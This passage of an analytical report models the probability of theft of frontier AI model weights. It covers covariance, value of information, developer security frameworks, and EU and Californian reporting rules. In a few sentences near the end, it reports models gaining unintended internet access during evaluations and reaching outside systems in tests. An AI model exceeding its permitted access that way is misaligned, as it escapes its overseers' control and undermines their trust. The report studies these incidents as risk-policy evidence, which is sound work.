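The calculation has so far treated theft probability and harm as unrelated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, which makes them attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to states. Among closed models, one that is unusually good at hacking may likewise attract more thieves, and it may also do more damage once stolen. A capable stolen model could contribute to all three of the ways AI can increase cyber risk that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* distinguishes: more attacks, a higher chance that each succeeds, and better-defended or more valuable victims.

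Let P be the uncertain theft probability and S the uncertain gap between R_stolen and R_closed. The expected added risk is the mean of P × S, written E[PS]. The covariance of P and S measures whether they tend to be high together:

Cov(P, S) = E[(P − E[P]) × (S − E[S])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[PS] − E[P] × E[S] − E[P] × E[S] + E[P] × E[S], which simplifies to E[PS] − E[P] × E[S]. The expected total is therefore:

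E[R] = E[R_closed] + E[P] × E[S] + Cov(P, S)

Multiplying the two averages omits the last term. Suppose that a developer's next model is equally likely to be ordinary or a strong hacker. If it is ordinary, P is 4% and S is 0.2 percentage points. If it is a strong hacker, P is 16% and S is 1.6. The averages are 10% and 0.9, as in the running example, and they give a total of 0.19%. The correct added risk is:

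(0.04 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 1.6) / 2 = 0.132 percentage points

The total is therefore 0.232%, and the covariance is 0.042. If the developer guarded the strong hacker so well that the two theft probabilities swapped, the covariance would be negative and the total would fall to 0.148%. Protecting the most dangerous model best can thus reduce the expected total without lowering the average theft probability.

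An assessor can avoid the covariance term by calculating the total separately for each kind of model and then averaging, as in this example. That becomes impractical with many uncertain inputs. Clemen and Reilly (1999) note that the number of judgements needed to describe how inputs depend on one another can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten inputs that can each be high or low have 1,024 combinations. They suggest using a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Experts then need only provide a distribution for each input and measures of how strongly the inputs are related, such as a correlation for each of the 45 pairs among ten inputs.

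Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total in thousands of runs, each with inputs drawn at random from their distributions. If the simulation draws theft probability and harm independently, it sets their covariance to zero, and adding more runs doesn't change that. Drawing them jointly with a copula preserves the dependence between them.

A rough upper bound on the error is easy to calculate, because the covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and a correlation can't exceed 1. In the posterior with d at 0.3, the standard deviation of the annual theft probability is 7.2 percentage points. If the standard deviation of S is 0.9 percentage points, equal to its mean, a correlation of 0.5 would add 0.032 points and raise the total from 0.186% to 0.218%. A correlation of 1 would add the maximum, 0.065 points, for a total of 0.25%. If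 the limit on the total were 0.3%, the assessor wouldn't need to estimate the correlation.

### Which evidence would be worth most?

Murray and colleagues argue that risk models can guide testing by showing which sources of uncertainty are largest and where more evaluation would help most. A simple way to find these is to vary each input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed. Below, the range for the theft rate is the posterior's 90% interval, while the ranges for d and R_stolen are invented.

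| Input | Range | Total risk | Can it cross a 0.3% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability (d) | 1 to 0.1 | 0.151% to 0.206% | No |
| Theft rate | 0.012 to 0.27 a year | 0.111% to 0.313% | Barely |
| R_stolen | 0.3% to 3% | 0.119% to 0.376% | Yes |

R_stolen has the largest effect on the total, even though its range is only 2.7 percentage points wide and the range for the theft rate moves p by about 22 points. Each percentage point of R_stolen changes the total by 0.095 points, about ten times the 0.009 points for each percentage point of p.

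Even when an input has a large effect, evidence about it is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose the developer can buy security that would prevent theft entirely, at a price it considers equivalent to 0.12 percentage points of annual risk. The expected benefit is 0.095 × 0.9, or 0.086 percentage points, so on current evidence the developer shouldn't buy it.

Suppose R_stolen has a 75% chance of being 0.4% and a 25% chance of being 2.8%, so its mean is still 1%. If a study showed that it was 2.8%, the benefit would be 0.257 points, and the developer would gain 0.137 points by changing its decision. If the study showed 0.4%, the developer would keep its original plan. The expected gain from commissioning the study is therefore 25% of 0.137, or 0.034 points. Statisticians call this the expected value of perfect information.

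By the same calculation, learning the theft rate would be worth 0.014 points. The security is worth buying if the annual theft probability is above 13.3%. There is about a 25% chance that it is, but usually only slightly. Learning d would be worth nothing, because even if d were 0.1, p would be 11.8% and the benefit would be 0.106 points, which is less than the cost.

These rankings can easily change. If the security cost only 0.1 points, a d of 0.1 would justify buying it, and evidence on d would have some value. If the security cost 0.12 points and R_stolen were certain to be between 0.8% and 1.2%, more precise evidence about R_stolen would be worthless, because the security's benefit would be at most 0.105 points. The assessor should begin with the decision, find the values of each input that would reverse it, and estimate how likely those values are.

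The value of perfect information is also an upper limit, and some evidence is worth far less. If the developer waited another year and no thefts from any of the five developers became public, p would fall from 9.5% to 8.7%, and the decision would stay the same. There is about a 14% chance that at least one theft would become public. A single one would raise p to 14.1%, just enough to justify the security. The expected value of waiting for this evidence is about 0.002 points, before subtracting the loss from going without the security in the meantime.

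Better detection would make each later year more informative. If every theft became public from now on, a year without one would lower p to 7.2%, instead of 8.7% with current detection. A complete audit of the past 15 lab-years could change p more. Under the example's assumptions, the audit has a 44% chance of finding nothing, which would lower p to 5.7%. Finding one secret theft would leave p almost unchanged, at 9.3%, because the audit would also have shown that the other years had no thefts. Finding two would raise it to 12.8%, still below the 13.3% needed to justify the security, so the audit would have to find at least three.

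## Do published AI risk assessments use a theft probability, and should they?

Frontier developers mostly handle theft by setting a security standard and describing the remaining risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives no probability of theft in its chapters on chemical and biological weapons or in its appendix on weight security.

### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic treats theft differently depending on the model. It keeps its weaker models under lighter protections, called ASL-2, and argues that they add little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them. In effect, Anthropic sets the probability of theft, p, to 1 for these models and accepts the resulting risk. For stronger models, which have ASL-3 protections, the argument depends on the weights staying private. Anthropic believes that stealing them would be "very challenging" for most attackers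 and that a thief would be unlikely to make a stolen model widely available.

Anthropic does not design ASL-3 to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or insiders with access to the systems that process weights. In the earlier panel example, the annual probability of theft was 8% for states, 1.5% for criminal groups and 0.8% for employees acting alone. Even if ASL-3 stopped every criminal and every employee, p would fall only from 10.1% to 8%, and the total risk from 0.191% to 0.172%.

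The exclusions are easier to defend for the harm this chapter covers, an attack by an individual or small group with limited resources. A state that stole the weights would probably not share them with such people. But an excluded insider might, and if the insider published the weights, these attackers could get them.

Anthropic also widened its exclusions in May 2025, from explicitly excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to excluding all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). The change made the standard easier to meet without making theft less likely.

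Words such as "unlikely" are hard to use in a calculation. US intelligence agencies define "unlikely" as 20% to 45%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines it as anything up to 33%. If a developer called theft unlikely within a year, the total in the running example would be 0.28% to 0.51% by the agencies' definition and 0.1% to 0.4% by the panel's. Both ranges include 0.3%, so if that were the limit, readers could not tell whether the total exceeded it.

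Anthropic does give a number for jailbreaks, another way around its safeguards. It expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak for its ASL-3 models to be available at most one day in every five to ten, and it knew of none in the six months or more before the February report. A jailbreak available one day in ten would leave a model without safeguards for the same expected share of the year as a 10% chance of the weights being stolen for the full year. By Anthropic's reasoning, theft would still be worse, because a stolen copy works without interruption and at full capability. The company thinks that a would-be attacker needs help over weeks or months and that most jailbreaks make the model less capable.

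Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model itself acts harmfully, from "very low" to "low". The policy history describes the risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", but these ratings only rank it, so readers can't tell how much the risk rose.

The August edition divides each part of misalignment risk into the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nothing prevents, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Theft would fit the same structure, but the August appendix on weight security instead lists controls and again excludes capable states and sophisticated insiders, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer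 can currently keep such attackers out.

Anthropic's system cards, which accompany its model releases, raise a different problem. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as Anthropic sells them, as one model with extra safeguards on Fable 5 for general use and fewer on Mythos 5 for trusted partners. The two products have different values of R_closed, but they share the same p and R_stolen because their weights are identical. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, no matter how good Fable 5's filters are.

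### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses theft by requiring security controls. A model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity must have controls that meet a matching standard. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate controls. These rules may not last, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August.

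OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law. Its risk assessments cover released models. They cover internal models only in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. A thief might prefer an unreleased model, but the assessments don't clearly cover an ordinary theft of one.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends security in line with SL2 for a model that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. This is the clearest example of a required security level, but RAND's levels don't give a probability of theft.

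The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows developers to include a theft probability in their risk estimates but doesn't require it. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter agree to name the attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. They also agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words rather than numbers. The Code waives its security requirements for any model less capable than one that is already free to download, which makes sense if a thief would gain nothing over the public model.

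### Four treatments of the same example

The table applies four treatments to the running example, with R_closed at 0.1%, R_stolen at 1% and a limit of 0.3%. The range in the last row is the 90% interval from the earlier Bayesian update.

| Treatment | Annual risk | Within the limit? | Effect of halving the theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 0.1% | Yes | None |
| p = 1 | 1% | No | None |
| Required security level, no number | Not calculated | Unknown | None, unless the developer reaches a higher level |
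| p between 1.2% and 24%, mean 9.5% | 0.111% to 0.313%, mean 0.186% | Yes on average, but not at the top of the range | Mean falls to 0.145% |

Setting p to 0 accurately describes the developer's own service and is the right choice for comparing two sets of filters. Clymer and colleagues do this in their safety case and state the assumption. Quoting the result without the assumption would be misleading, because in this example the result leaves out almost half of the expected risk.

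Setting the theft probability p to 1 requires no knowledge of spies or security. If the risk is acceptable even then, as Anthropic argues for its ASL-2 models, the assessor doesn't need to estimate p. But the result doesn't depend on how well a developer protects its weights, so a company with ordinary office security gets the same result as one at SL4. Setting p to 1 isn't always cautious either, because R_open can understate the risk of espionage or sabotage by a state.

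A great advantage of a required security level is that an auditor can check it. An auditor can confirm that two people must approve access to the weights, for example, but not that p is 9.5%. Engineers can also use the level to decide what to build. But a level doesn't show how often attackers will try to steal the weights, or how many attackers it doesn't cover. If a level means a 95% chance of stopping one two-month attempt, as Dean assumes, then a single persistent attacker would bring p to between 5% and 26%. The total would be between 0.145% and 0.34%, so a developer could meet the required level and still exceed the limit.

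Security levels can also be less binding than they sound. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic sets out its plans for better security in "roadmaps" and describes their goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

An explicit range for p shows whether the conclusion depends on the probability of theft. In the example, the conclusion changes only near the top of the range. The range can still mislead because it covers only uncertainty about p. If R_stolen could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, the total could be anywhere from 0.10% to 0.79%. A developer that wants to avoid being wrong can also choose a range too wide to be useful.

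A good assessment would use both the level and the range. The level determines what the developer has to do, and the developer can use the range to test whether that is enough. If a developer published R_closed and R_stolen, readers could apply any theft probability they found plausible, so the two figures would be worth publishing even if the developer refused to estimate p. A developer that can't estimate either figure gains little from a precise p, because it has nothing to combine it with.

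### Does a number claim too much?

The most common objection is that a figure such as 9.5% suggests knowledge that nobody has. In the earlier calculation, that figure depended on a panel's prior and an invented detection probability, and reasonable alternatives gave results from 2.6% to 13.3%. Readers tend to remember the number and forget the range. The blogger thezvi similarly doubts that anyone knows how to add up the harms in Anthropic's misalignment equation or use the result, while accepting that the equation is true by definition.

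The objection is a good reason to round p to 10% and publish the range with it. It is a weaker reason to leave p out, because an assessment that omits theft treats p as exactly 0, which is a more precise estimate than any panel would give. Often it is enough to know whether p is above or below the break-even value, which is 22% in the example.

Developers already make expensive decisions that depend on p. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, on a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property. The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. In the running example, cutting p from 10% to 5% would remove 0.045 percentage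 points of annual risk, while cutting it from 1% to 0.5% would remove a tenth as much. The pause could be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, and outsiders cannot tell which case applies.

In November, Anthropic announced another delay, this time of six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That is a sensible test for people inside the company, and a published threshold would let others apply it too.

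### Attackers who respond to defences

A deeper objection is that theft has no stable frequency, because thieves, unlike storms, respond to defences by looking for the weakest point. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox criticised a formula that US agencies used for terrorism, which multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the resulting loss. Cox argued that attackers choose targets partly by how well defended they are and how much damage they can do, so the three factors depend on one another and multiplying separate estimates can give badly wrong results.

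The US National Research Council reached a similar view in its 2010 review of risk analysis at the Department of Homeland Security. It accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but found that simply multiplying the three is inadequate for terrorism because they are not independent.

The running example shows how large the error can be. Suppose attackers make five attempts a year through the developer's network, each with a 2% chance of success, so p is 9.6%. The developer then improves its network security and cuts that chance to 0.5%. If attackers carried on as before, p would fall to 2.5%. But if they switched to bribing staff, with a 1.5% chance per attempt, p would be 7.3%, and the developer would get about a third of the reduction it expected.

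Better safeguards against misuse can make theft more likely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes other routes, such as distillation and accounts with weak identity checks. Suppose a developer halves R_closed to 0.05% by improving its filters, while R_stolen stays at 1%. If p remains at 10%, the total falls from 0.19% to 0.145%. But if people blocked by the filters turn to theft and push p above 14.7%, the total rises above 0.19%. Such a large shift seems improbable because few people who want to misuse a chatbot are able to steal its weights, but a state that currently relies on distillation might be able to.

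The weighted sum is still valid, because it doesn't require theft and harm to be independent. The objection applies to how an assessor estimates p. An estimate based on past attacks assumes that attackers will behave as before, so the assessor should consider what they would do after seeing the new defences. A simple precaution is to assume that every attempt uses the best remaining route, which gives the 7.3% above.

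Thieves can also switch to another developer. If one developer halves its theft probability from 10% to 5% and a rival's rises from 10% to 14%, the public benefits much less than the first developer's assessment suggests. Anthropic's reports already separate the risk its own models add from the risk if every developer behaved the same way, and theft estimates should make the same distinction.

### Could publishing the figure help thieves?

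A developer that published a theft probability of 30% might attract thieves, and if several developers published figures, thieves could compare them to choose their first target. But they would learn little from the figures about how to get in. Anthropic has already said publicly that its security isn't designed to stop capable states, and a foreign intelligence service would probably learn more from that than from an estimate of about 10%. The details behind the estimate, such as the weakest route or the results of each red-team exercise, are far more sensitive than the figure itself.

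In one of its risk reports, Anthropic removed text that could increase misuse or reveal commercial secrets, but showed it to an internal review team and planned to show it to some external reviewers. A developer could similarly show reviewers its estimate of p and the basis for it, and tell the public only whether p was below the break-even value. Regulators could also publish an average across developers, which would not show thieves how the developers rank.

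Dishonest estimates may be a bigger problem than secrecy. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to report a low p, and a secret theft would not prove the estimate wrong. External reviewers would therefore need the power to state their own estimate, not just comment on the developer's.

### Which laws would produce data on theft?

European rules come closest to requiring developers to report weight theft specifically. Developers that sign the EU Code agree to tell the European Commission's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights, within five days of becoming aware that their model is involved. They must then provide updates and a final report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta declined.

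The underlying duty to report serious incidents comes from the EU's AI Act and has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Code's explicit mention of weights matters because the Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes.

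California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, will provide almost no evidence about the probability of theft (p), though it might eventually provide some about the risk once a model is stolen (R_stolen). It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to, or theft of, model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and kept it without causing such harm, the developer would not have to report the theft. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of incidents in anonymised, combined form.

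Both laws also depend on the developer noticing. After reading Anthropic's August report, thezvi pointed out that the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review. These incidents show that a deadline can start very late if it runs from when the developer becomes aware, though they were not thefts.

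Suppose all five developers in the earlier example discovered 60% of thefts and reported every theft they discovered. Each year without a report would add three effective lab-years. Five such years would bring the 95% upper bound on the theft rate down to 0.2 per developer per year. Reports to the AI Office are not automatically public, so they would raise the detection probability d for an outside assessor only if the office published a count.

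Stock-market rules may add more to the public record. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors. A company would find it hard to argue that the theft of a flagship model was immaterial. The rule already covers Google's parent company and Meta, and it would cover Anthropic once its shares are listed. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's filing has already made public four cases in which its models reached outside systems during tests.

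Developers could also publish theft data in regular risk reports. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers be required to publish such a report at least every six months. If developers also reported how many serious attempts to steal the weights they had detected, and how far each attempt got, assessors would have data even in years without a theft.
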